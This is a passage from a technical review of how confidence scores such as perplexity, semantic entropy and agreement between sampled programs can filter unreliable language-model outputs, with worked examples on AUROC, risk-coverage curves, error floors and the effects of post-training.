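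The table assumes that the AUROC stays the same as the model improves, but it may not. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points on every dataset, but for Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC of the scores based on its own confidence often fell substantially. They also compared error rates before and after training at equal coverage, using an agreement score and a probe of the model's internal activations. The error rate still fell in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 percentage points on average.

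### Why the AUROC does not determine the cost

AUROC counts all pairs of a correct and a wrong output equally. But coverage under a strict error limit depends mainly on the ranking among the most trusted outputs, because the filter refuses the rest whatever their order. Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore have very different coverage at the same error limit.

We can show this by letting the two normal distributions differ in spread. Wrong outputs still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while correct ones have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The AUROC is then $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, a formula given in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*. All three scores below have an AUROC of 0.85, and the base error rate is again 30%:

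| Standard deviation of correct outputs' scores | Refused, 10% selective limit | Refused, 5% selective limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 48% | no threshold meets the limit |

At the 10% limit, the three scores' refusal rates differ by only eight percentage points. At 5%, the first score refuses half of the outputs, while no threshold on the third meets the limit. The third score's correct outputs cluster around a moderately good score, so the very best scores go mostly to wrong outputs. Its selective risk is lowest, at 9.5%, when it releases about 37% of the outputs. If the developer tightens the threshold until only the top 1% pass, the risk rises to 30%, the same as with no filter. Hughes describes the same reversal for diagnostic tests whose scores vary by different amounts in sick and healthy people.

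Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define ranking error at each level of coverage as the accuracy a filter loses when it accepts that share of outputs but chooses the wrong ones. They also show why converting a score into a calibrated probability does little to reduce this loss. If the conversion preserves the order of the outputs, a filter with the same coverage releases the same ones.

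### The error floor

The equal-variance model is optimistic because its likelihood ratio grows without bound as the threshold tightens, so any score that is better than chance can meet any selective limit if the system refuses enough. Real scores may have an error floor. If a share $q$ of even the best-scored outputs is wrong, and outputs with worse scores are wrong at least as often, then no threshold can bring selective risk below $q$.

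The risk can have a floor even when the AUROC is very high. In the example of 700 correct and 300 wrong outputs, 45 of the wrong ones might be confident errors whose scores are distributed like those of the correct outputs, perhaps because the model learned a common misconception. If the score ranks the other 255 errors below everything else, its AUROC is 0.925. A threshold that removes those 255 leaves 745 outputs, of which 45, or 6.0%, are wrong. Tightening it further removes correct outputs and confident errors at the same rate, so the risk stays at 6.0%. Under a 5% selective limit, the system has to refuse everything. It could answer some tasks within that limit only if there were at most 36 confident errors.

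A marginal limit has no such floor, because further refusals keep removing errors from the total. Releasing the 745 outputs gives a marginal risk of 4.5%, within a 5% limit.

Phillips and colleagues found floors in practice on biomedical questions, which Ministral 8B got wrong about half the time. None of the scores based on the model's uncertainty, including average negative log-probability and a score based on agreement between samples, brought selective risk below 15% without refusing nearly everything. Combining the agreement score with a probe lowered the floor, even though the AUROC was 0.79 for the combination and 0.81 for the agreement score alone. That difference is within the noise for only 150 test questions, but AUROC still did not reflect the improvement.

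Phillips and colleagues also tuned a threshold for each limit on selective risk between 5% and 30% and compared the limit with the error rate on new questions. For the average negative log-probability on TriviaQA, the mean difference was 3 percentage points for Ministral and between 18 and 28 for the other three models. Some of these differences don't reflect errors in released answers, because when a threshold released nothing, they counted the model's base error rate in place of the undefined selective risk. The thresholds also didn't guarantee the limits, because they chose the loosest one that looked acceptable on the calibration set, without the statistical corrections that a guarantee requires.

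Grading mistakes can account for part of a measured error floor. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to grade answers and had people check 300 of its decisions. The model had failed to give credit for 25 answers that the human graders considered correct. If such mistakes also affect the most trusted answers, the measured error rate will stay above zero even when all of those answers are correct.

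### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots a filter's selective risk, on the vertical axis, against its coverage, on the horizontal axis, at every threshold. At the right-hand end, the system releases every output, so the risk equals the base error rate, $e$. Further left, the system refuses more. A random score gives a flat line on average. With a perfect score, the risk is zero until coverage exceeds the share of correct outputs, $1-e$, and then rises to $e$ as the filter releases the wrong ones.

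To apply an error limit, draw a horizontal line at α and find the point furthest to the right where the curve is on or below it. The coverage at that point is the largest share of tasks that the system can answer within the limit. Consider two scores that rank the same ten outputs, three of which are wrong. Score A places the wrong outputs fifth, seventh and eighth, while score B places them first, ninth and tenth:

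| Coverage | Selective risk, score A | Selective risk, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 17% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% | 14% |
| 80% | 38% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 33% | 22% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

Scores A and B both have an AUROC of 0.67. Under a 10% error limit, the model can answer four tasks using A but none using B, because the output B ranks as most reliable is wrong. Under a 15% limit, it can still answer only four using A, but it can answer eight using B.

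Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. For ten outputs this is the average of the ten risks, which is 0.17 for A and 0.32 for B. By this measure A is almost twice as good, even though B answers twice as many tasks under the 15% limit. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that when two curves cross, the better choice depends on the operating point, which the area does not reflect. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the expected risk if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. A developer with a fixed error limit does not choose coverage that way, and most of the area may come from coverage levels at which the system would break the limit.

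The area also mixes the quality of the ranking with the base error rate, so a more accurate model can have a smaller area even if its score ranks outputs less well. Coverage at a fixed error limit also depends on both, but it shows directly how many tasks the system can do. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports this coverage alongside the area. It also reports the risk on separate test data, which is needed to check that the filter met its target.

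Filter results need to include both coverage, the share of questions answered, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two filters for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. The first scored each answer by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. With this filter, the model answered 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The second used a version of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to recognise correct ones. It was better on both measures, with 30.9% of questions answered and 14.5% of those answers wrong. Marginal risk, the share of all questions answered wrongly, was almost the same for both filters (4.6% and 4.5%) and would have hidden the difference.

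## Why does perplexity separate right from wrong outputs poorly?

Outputs with low perplexity are right more often than others, but the correlation is weak. In trivia tests by Phillips and colleagues, the average AUROC was 0.65. The causes are the averaging of log-probabilities, what models learn from text, and the later training that turns them into assistants.

### One doubtful token among many

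One wrong character can break a program. If a loop should include the last item of a list and the model writes `<` instead of `<=`, the program fails its tests even if the rest is correct. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, give this as one reason uncertainty measures developed for prose may not work for code.

Perplexity hides a single low-probability token by averaging it with the others. Suppose a model writes a 40-token program in which 39 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the comparison operator has a probability of 0.30. The program's perplexity is 1.04. If all 40 tokens instead had a probability of 0.95, the perplexity would be 1.05, so a filter would rate that program less reliable even though every token in it was highly probable. The order would reverse only if the operator's probability fell below 0.19.

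The longer the output, the less a single doubtful token counts:

| Length in tokens | Perplexity, all tokens at 0.99 | Perplexity, one token at 0.30 and the rest at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.010 | 1.138 |
| 40 | 1.010 | 1.041 |
| 400 | 1.010 | 1.013 |

With a threshold of 1.05, the system refuses the ten-token output and releases the two longer ones, although the model gave the critical token the same probability in all three.

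In short factual answers, the first token is often the decisive one. Rare names break into several tokens, and once the model has written the first, the rest follow almost automatically. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this pattern to analyze confident errors. They call an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95, equivalent to a perplexity of at most 1.053. A one-token answer reaches that level only if its token has a probability of at least 0.95, but a ten-token name can reach it with a first-token probability of 0.60 if the model is certain of the other nine tokens.

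Perplexity also gives harmless and critical choices the same weight. If the model gave the operator a probability close to 1 but the variable name `total` only 0.30, because `result` or `count` would have worked equally well, the perplexity is again 1.04. Scores that use only the least certain tokens avoid averaging them with the rest, but they still don't distinguish an uncertain operator from an uncertain name.

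### Several wordings of one answer

Variable names are one example of a wider problem, which is that a model assigns probability to exact strings, while a user cares only about what the string means or does. Suppose a model can phrase the correct answer to a question in five ways, each with a probability of 0.15, and gives the remaining 0.25 to a wrong answer that has only one phrasing. The model answers correctly 75% of the time, but its most likely string is wrong. If all six strings have five tokens, each correct one has a perplexity of 1.46 and the wrong one has 1.32. A filter that refuses outputs with a perplexity above 1.4 would therefore release only the wrong answer.

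This probably affects programs more than short answers. A programmer can rename variables, replace a loop with a single expression or reorder independent lines without changing the result. Rakasi and colleagues point out that programs with different syntax can do the same thing and that nearly identical programs can behave quite differently. A perplexity filter can therefore rate a task with dozens of good solutions as harder than a task with one standard solution, even if the model solves both equally often.

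Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) show in *Know When You're Wrong* that how well an output's probability separates right from wrong can depend heavily on where the remaining probability goes. For classification tasks with fixed labels, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all valid labels, which excludes the probability the model gave to other strings. This raised the AUROC by up to 33.1% compared with the raw probability. The same correction is impossible for open-ended answers because nobody can list all the valid outputs, so for those tasks they had the model judge its own answer and used the probability of "Yes". Consistency scores instead group sampled outputs that mean or do the same thing.

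### Long and short outputs

Using the sum of log-probabilities instead of the average would penalise long outputs. A correct 100-token program in which each token has probability 0.97 has a sum of −3.05. A three-token guess in which each token has probability 0.40 has a sum of −2.75, so it ranks higher than the program. Perplexity uses the average, which gives 1.03 for the program and 2.5 for the guess, where lower is better.

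Perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token, so it ignores that a longer output has more places to go wrong. If each token's probability were also its chance of being right, independently of the others, then at 0.99 per token a 20-token output would be entirely right 82% of the time and a 500-token output only 0.7% of the time. Both would have a perplexity of 1.01. Summing the log-probabilities instead accounts for length but exaggerates its effect, because many tokens in real outputs can vary without harm. Whether the sum or the average ranks outputs better depends on the task.

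Kotti and colleagues found no relationship between the typical length of files in a programming language and the perplexity of those files. We would expect this because perplexity is an average over tokens. However, they compared only 14 languages and caution that a larger sample might show an effect.

### Familiar text and correct text

Perplexity also depends on the kind of text. Kotti and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small general-purpose model, on 72 GitHub files in each of the 14 languages. They chose projects with GNU licences to make it less likely that the model had seen the files in training, since the GitHub code used to train the original Llama came from projects with other licences. C#, Java, Ruby, CSS and HTML had the lowest median perplexity, while Perl, R and C++ had the highest. Comments raised perplexity in most languages, perhaps because the English in them is less predictable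 than code, but removing them barely changed how the languages ranked.

There is little evidence for their suggestion that strongly typed languages are more predictable because type declarations give the model clearer context. C++ declares types but still had high perplexity, which they attribute to its complexity or age. Ruby does not require type declarations and had among the lowest perplexity, and CSS and HTML are hardly comparable with either. A language's share of the Llama training data did not explain its perplexity. When they repeated the measurement with eight other models, Perl's perplexity was always high and Java's always low, but the rest of the ranking depended on the model, and related models tended to agree.

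None of these measurements included correctness. If models write worse Perl than Java, the higher perplexity of Perl is a useful warning. If they write both equally well, the difference is noise that makes the filter's ranking worse. Take four programs with invented perplexities:

| Program | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Correct Java | 1.2 |
| Wrong Java | 1.3 |
| Correct Perl | 1.5 |
| Wrong Perl | 1.7 |

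Within each language, the correct program has the lower perplexity, so the AUROC is 1. Pooling the languages lowers it to 0.75, because the wrong Java program has a lower perplexity than the correct Perl program. A single threshold of 1.4 releases both Java programs and refuses both Perl programs. A separate threshold for each language would solve this, but each would need its own calibration data.

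Memorised text can lower the perplexity of an output and so hide weak code. Kotti and colleagues cite earlier work in which low perplexity often indicated that a code model had memorised a passage, including licences and documentation. Suppose a model writes a 40-token function and gives each token a probability of 0.70. The function's perplexity is 1.43. If the model first outputs a memorised 200-token licence header at 0.999 per token, the perplexity of the whole file falls to 1.06, although the function is unchanged.

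### Confident errors

In the examples so far, the token probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty, but perplexity obscures it. When a model is confidently wrong, the probabilities may not show any uncertainty. Xie and colleagues explain that next-token training makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Suppose a certain sentence about the Great Wall of China ends, in 80% of the texts that contain it, with the claim that the wall is visible from the Moon. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give the false claim a probability of about 0.8, and its perplexity would be low because it predicts text well.

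Repetition lowers perplexity because a model can easily predict a copy of a passage already in its output. If a model writes 20 tokens with a probability of 0.50 each, the perplexity is 2. If it then repeats the passage nine times with a probability of 0.99 per token, the perplexity of the whole output drops to 1.08. A system that refuses outputs with perplexity above 1.5 would refuse the original passage but release the output that contains it ten times.

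A model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it has answered the same question correctly before. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in repeated attempts. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a child wanting help with a school project, and collected the errors. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's margin over the second most likely one, and by how much sampled answers differed in meaning. Even with the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors on each measure, between 10% and 40% of the errors were classed as confident.

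Some errors will always pass a threshold when the two score distributions overlap, so this result alone could be noise. To check, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors from two settings. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, the two sets overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. The same facts therefore tended to produce confident errors in both settings. Moving from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 27-billion-parameter one did not help.

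Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the test with three models and found that 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts were made with high confidence. These percentages are not error rates for ordinary use, because both studies used prompts chosen to make models fail on questions they could answer, and left out errors caused by missing knowledge.

Huang and colleagues used ordinary factual questions and included errors caused by missing knowledge. They sampled ten new answers for each confident error. In models trained as assistants, 68.4% of these errors were stable, meaning the model repeated the same wrong name. They also tried to filter out confident errors from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by setting a threshold on its token-level uncertainty. When the filter had to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, it caught only 16 of 324 confident errors. A filter allowed to refuse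 more correct answers could catch more errors, but the system would answer fewer questions.

### What post-training changes

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of its training text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, or with preference optimisation on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Xie and colleagues argue that these steps affect probabilities differently. Supervised fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, so the probabilities continue to follow frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earns an above-average reward, so over many updates even a small advantage can bring a token's probability close to 1.

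Rewards may also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score.

In 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a loss of calibration after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured this loss in six newer open models on multiple-choice questions, using expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Instruction tuning raised this error by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 and 1.1 points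 respectively.

Poor calibration does not necessarily make a filter worse. If a model is overconfident but its scores still rank the outputs in the same order, the filter only needs a new threshold. Xie and colleagues tested five assistant models on seven tasks and found average calibration errors between 0.11 and 0.26, but the average AUROCs were still between 0.75 and 0.81. After further supervised fine-tuning, the AUROC of one of these models, Qwen3-4B, rose from 0.81 to 0.88. They used label probabilities and the model's judgements of its own answers as scores, so this is only indirect evidence about the perplexity of free text.

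Huang and colleagues come closer to a perplexity filter. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, always taking the likeliest next token. The number of wrong answers with a perplexity of at most 1.053 rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The next table, calculated from their counts, shows how a filter with this fixed threshold would perform:

| Model | Base: answers released | Base: wrong share of those | Tuned: answers released | Tuned: wrong share of those |
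|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 4% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 3% | 31% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 3% | 25% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% | 3% | 24% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 4% | 40% | 23% |

A threshold that keeps selective risk under 5% for every base model fails to do so for every tuned model. This is partly because tuning raised the probabilities of correct answers too, which made the same threshold much looser. The tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate overall than the base models.

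We can separate the shift in probabilities from a loss of ranking quality by fitting the equal-variance model from the previous section to the counts. The estimated AUROC falls for three of the five pairs, with the largest drop for Mistral-7B, from 0.86 to 0.79. It rises slightly for the other two (from 0.85 to 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B). These estimates are rough because they use only one threshold per model. Still, they suggest that tuning damaged the ranking far less than one would infer from a 35-fold increase in confident errors, and that much of the increase comes from using the old threshold on the tuned model. Ranking quality does sometimes fall, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B in the training experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

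Huang and colleagues also asked whether the chat format was responsible. They tested three tuned models with the official chat format and with the plain prompts that the base models had received, and concluded that changes to the model's weights account for most of the increase in confident errors. Their counts support this only weakly:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Share of the increase that remains without the chat format |
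|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |

The chat format removes most of the increase for two of the three models, so a threshold calibrated on plain prompts may be far too loose in a chat product. The exact shares are uncertain because the counts differ from those in the main comparison, where the tuned Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors.

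The weights do matter, and Huang and colleagues trace part of their effect to direct preference optimisation. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens, so training keeps widening the gap however large it already is. Training Mistral-7B for eight passes over the data instead of one raised its confident errors from 1,630 to 2,409. With a limit on the gap, eight passes produced 1,559 confident errors. After a single pass, the limit reduced them by only 2.4%, so it helps mainly in long training runs.

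### How much information is left?

Perplexity does carry information about correctness. Among the base Mistral-7B model's answers, 4% of those with a perplexity of 1.053 or less were wrong, compared with 53% of the rest. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments with altered settings, correct answers generally had higher certainty than errors, even though the researchers had looked for cases in which certainty fails to indicate correctness. Similarly, Kotti and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ray and others in which buggy code was less predictable to language models.

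Rakasi and colleagues measured how strong the link is for generated code. They correlated five scores with whether programs passed the tests of HumanEval for three small models. Perplexity was not one of the five, but mean token entropy is close to it. At each step it measures how widely the model spread its probability over the vocabulary, and it then averages the result over all tokens. A perfect measure of uncertainty would have a correlation of −1 with success, and a useless one would have 0:

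| Score | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Confidence the model states in words | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Token entropy over several prompts | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Semantic entropy probe | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.42 |
| P(True) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The semantic entropy probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether sampled programs would behave differently from one another. P(True) is here the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, and its correlation is positive because it measures confidence. The same tests decide which programs count as correct, which partly explains why P(True) looks far better than the other scores. It also can't be computed for a user's task that comes without tests.

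Under the equal-variance model, and with the numbers of correct and wrong programs that Rakasi and colleagues report, the correlations for mean token entropy correspond to AUROCs of about 0.74 for Llama, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.63 for DeepSeek. Qwen solved 85% of the problems, but the system would have to refuse about 87% of them to keep errors to 5% of its released programs. For Llama, which solved 52%, it would have to refuse over 99% to meet the same limit. These figures are again illustrations from a simple model.

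Sharma and David (2025), whom Rakasi and colleagues cite, also found only a weak correlation between uncertainty scores and the correctness of code, but they could still bring wrong outputs close to zero through abstention.

Instead of refusing a task, a system can discard a doubtful output and generate another. Rakasi and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and on BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks involve real software libraries. The system made up to five attempts, stopping when the semantic entropy probe's score was good enough. The pass rate fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and rose by 6 points in the other. The individual results are noisy. Only 31 HumanEval problems were available for this test, so a 3-point fall there is a single problem, and the two falls on BigCodeBench were five and six of 155 tasks. Overall, though,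 resampling replaced more correct programs with wrong ones than the reverse. When the system instead kept generating until a program passed the tests, the pass rate rose in all six cases, by 6 to 26 points, but an improvement was expected because passing the tests was also the measure of success.

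## What do consistency scores measure, and what do they miss?

Consistency scores measure how much several outputs for the same task agree. The system gives the model the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups outputs that mean or do the same thing. It answers if enough outputs fall into one group and refuses otherwise. Unlike perplexity, a consistency score does not penalise a correct answer for having several wordings, provided the system recognises them as equivalent.

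### From samples to a score

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Seven answers agree, two agree on something else, and one differs from all the others.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues score each sampled answer by its match count, the number of other answers it resembles. They release the answer with the most matches, or refuse if it has too few. If seven of ten answers match only one another, each of the seven has a match count of 6. Zhou and colleagues score programs by the cluster ratio, the share of samples in the largest group, which is 0.7 in this example.

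Semantic entropy also depends on how the remaining samples are spread. If $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

It is 0 when all samples agree. With ten samples it cannot exceed 2.30, the value when no two agree.

| Split of ten samples | Match count | Cluster ratio | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.0 | 0 |
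| 9, 1 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7, 3 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 5, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

These scores can rank tasks in opposite orders. Semantic entropy is lower for an even split between two answers than for the 7, 2, 1 split, even though only the 7, 2, 1 split has a majority answer. Semantic entropy also gives one score for the whole task, which is 0.80 whether the user receives one of the seven agreeing answers or the answer that appeared only once. The system therefore needs a separate rule for choosing which answer to release.

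Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrating it with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers and 0.33 if the first two are merged because they mean the same thing. This version sums the probabilities of the strings in each group, so it needs token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a "discrete" version that only counts samples, as in the table, and found that it performed about as well.

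"Semantic entropy" does not always refer to the same calculation. Kuhn and colleagues estimated it from samples by averaging $-\log p$ over the groups without weighting them by size. For the shares in the table, this gives 1.42 for the 7, 2, 1 split, 1.20 for the 9, 1 split and 0.69 for the even split, so nearly unanimous answers score as more uncertain than evenly split ones. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, which removes the problem. Zhou and colleagues print the unweighted formula as an approximation of the weighted one, although the two can differ this much. A threshold on semantic entropy therefore means little unless we know which formula the software uses.

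Small samples add another error. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time. The estimated entropy is then 0, although the true value is 0.33. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites recent work showing that both the probability-weighted and counting versions underestimate semantic entropy.

### Comparing texts

Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when it answers a question about the capital of France. A small language model, trained to recognise entailment, checks both directions. The system compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The method was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on questions about a supplied text, measured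 against 300 generated answers that the researchers labelled by hand.

A general-purpose model can also make the comparison. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with people's. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the answering model judge how similar its own answers were.

Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question and grouped those with the same meaning. The answers fell into 1.9 groups on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which uses such groups, had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on the strings' length-normalised probabilities without grouping. Much of the benefit therefore comes from recognising equivalent answers, not just from sampling more than once.

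Requiring answers to entail each other before grouping them is sometimes too strict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The year does not entail the full date, so the system put them in different groups and classed a correct answer as unreliable. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". A looser rule would merge these answers, but it might also merge a right date with a wrong one from the same year.

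### Comparing programs by running them

For code, the system can compare behaviour directly. Zhou and colleagues run all the sampled programs on the same test inputs and group two programs together if their outputs match on every one. Variable names and the choice of loop don't affect the grouping, but a program with `<` instead of `<=` ends up in a different group if some test input reveals the difference. The comparison doesn't require the correct outputs, so the language model can write the test inputs itself.

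Some of those inputs will be invalid. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a function returning the $n$-th Fibonacci number but doesn't define what should happen if $n$ is negative. One correct program might raise an error, another might return 0, and a third might call itself until Python stops it. Suppose ten correct programs split 4, 3, 3 on the input −1. The cluster ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and semantic entropy rises from 0 to 1.09. A filter that requires a ratio of 0.6 would refuse the task even though all ten programs are correct.

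To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues filter the tests before grouping the programs. They first discard any test that crashes too many programs. They then rank the remaining tests by output entropy and discard those with the highest, up to a fixed share of all tests. The limit is necessary because a test that divides the programs may also be a good one. If half of the programs return 0 for the zeroth Fibonacci number and half return 1, removing that test would merge right and wrong programs into one large group.

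The measure of benefit was abstention precision, the share of refused tasks that the model should have refused. Filtering raised it in all 16 combinations of four models, two datasets and two scores (cluster ratio and semantic entropy). The gains averaged about 8 percentage points and ranged from 0.1 to 29 points.

Even when the test inputs are valid, matching outputs don't prove that two programs are equivalent. Programs in the same group may still differ on an input that nobody tried, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically on every input.

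### If two programs disagree, at least one is wrong

In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) use this kind of comparison to bound the error. They define incoherence as the probability that two programs, sampled independently for the same task, give different outputs on a random input. They prove that incoherence is at most $2E$, where the error $E$ is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input.

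The proof takes two lines. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two programs, $x$ the input, and $f^*$ the function that gives the correct output:

$$f_1(x) \ne f_2(x) \;\Rightarrow\; f_1(x) \ne f^*(x) \ \text{ or } \ f_2(x) \ne f^*(x)$$

$$\Pr[f_1(x) \ne f_2(x)] \le \Pr[f_1(x) \ne f^*(x)] + \Pr[f_2(x) \ne f^*(x)] = 2E$$

If sampled programs disagree 30% of the time, the error is therefore at least 15%.

A cluster ratio puts an upper limit on the number of correct programs, because correct programs give the same output on every valid input and so all belong to one group. In the 7, 2, 1 split, at most seven of the ten programs can be correct. If the largest group contains only three programs, H@3 (the probability that three randomly chosen programs are all wrong) is at least 35/120, or 0.29. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.2 that Zhou and colleagues used, so refusing the task is right. But if all ten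 programs agree, they could all be correct or all be wrong.

A long run of agreement shows only that disagreement is rare. If 45 draws, each with two fresh programs and a new input, produce no disagreement, then incoherence (the probability that two programs disagree on an input) is at most 5% with 90% confidence. A model that always writes the same wrong program would pass this test even if its error rate were 100%.

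Valentin and colleagues tested the idea on 16 models, none newer than mid-2025, using 426 tasks from MBPP and the 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers then created 1,000 inputs per task by modifying the benchmark's test inputs, and used a reference program to identify errors. On average, a model's programs disagreed with one another on 69% of the MBPP tasks where it made errors and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where it did.

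There were no false positives, as the theorem requires when each input has exactly one correct output. But a disagreement only shows that the model sometimes fails at the task. If nine programs are correct and one is wrong, a filter that refuses after any disagreement withholds a good answer. Correctness on invalid inputs also depends on the reference program. The researchers' modifications include subtracting ten from an integer, which could turn a valid Fibonacci input into a negative one. A program that handles the negative input differently from the reference would count as wrong.

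When the ten programs agreed on every input tried, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval it was 5%, compared with 11%. The benefit varied widely between models:

| Model, on HumanEval | Average error | Tasks with errors that disagreement revealed | Average error when all programs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
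| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |

Full agreement among Claude 4 Opus's programs for the same task was hardly any evidence that they were correct. Detecting errors through consistency depends on whether a model's wrong programs differ from its other programs for that task. A low error rate does not explain the result by itself, because DeepSeek R1 was almost as accurate and its errors were much easier to detect.

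### Consistent but wrong answers

Samples from one model are not independent, because they come from the same weights. If the model learned a common misconception, it can repeat it in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and state that it does not help with systematic errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also acknowledge that checking for agreement cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives with complete certainty.

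Most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found in assistant models were repeated across samples. A perplexity filter misses these errors too, so both kinds of score can fail on the same question.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often all ten sampled answers fell into one group on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions. In the main test of an assistant model, this happened for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped answers by shared pairs of words, and for 79% when a model compared their meaning numerically. Semantic entropy is 0 for every question in the 40%, so it cannot rank them and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Average token entropy, which is closely related to perplexity, had an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions.

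This result is a counterexample to the claim that consistency scores are always better, but it is weak evidence for token-level scores. Token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.52 over the whole dataset, and semantic entropy based on entailment reached about 0.51 on a sample of 200 questions. Neither would be a useful filter on this dataset. The grading was also uncertain, since the model that judged the answers agreed only moderately with the dataset's reference answers.

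Post-training can make samples more alike, but the effect depends heavily on the model and how its developers trained it. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group on 1% of the questions, compared with 28.5% for the assistant version. The share was only 1% for the assistant version of Mistral-7B and 5.5% for that of Llama-3.2-3B. In one family of models, Liu found that it rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after direct preference optimisation.

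### When the temperature hides disagreement

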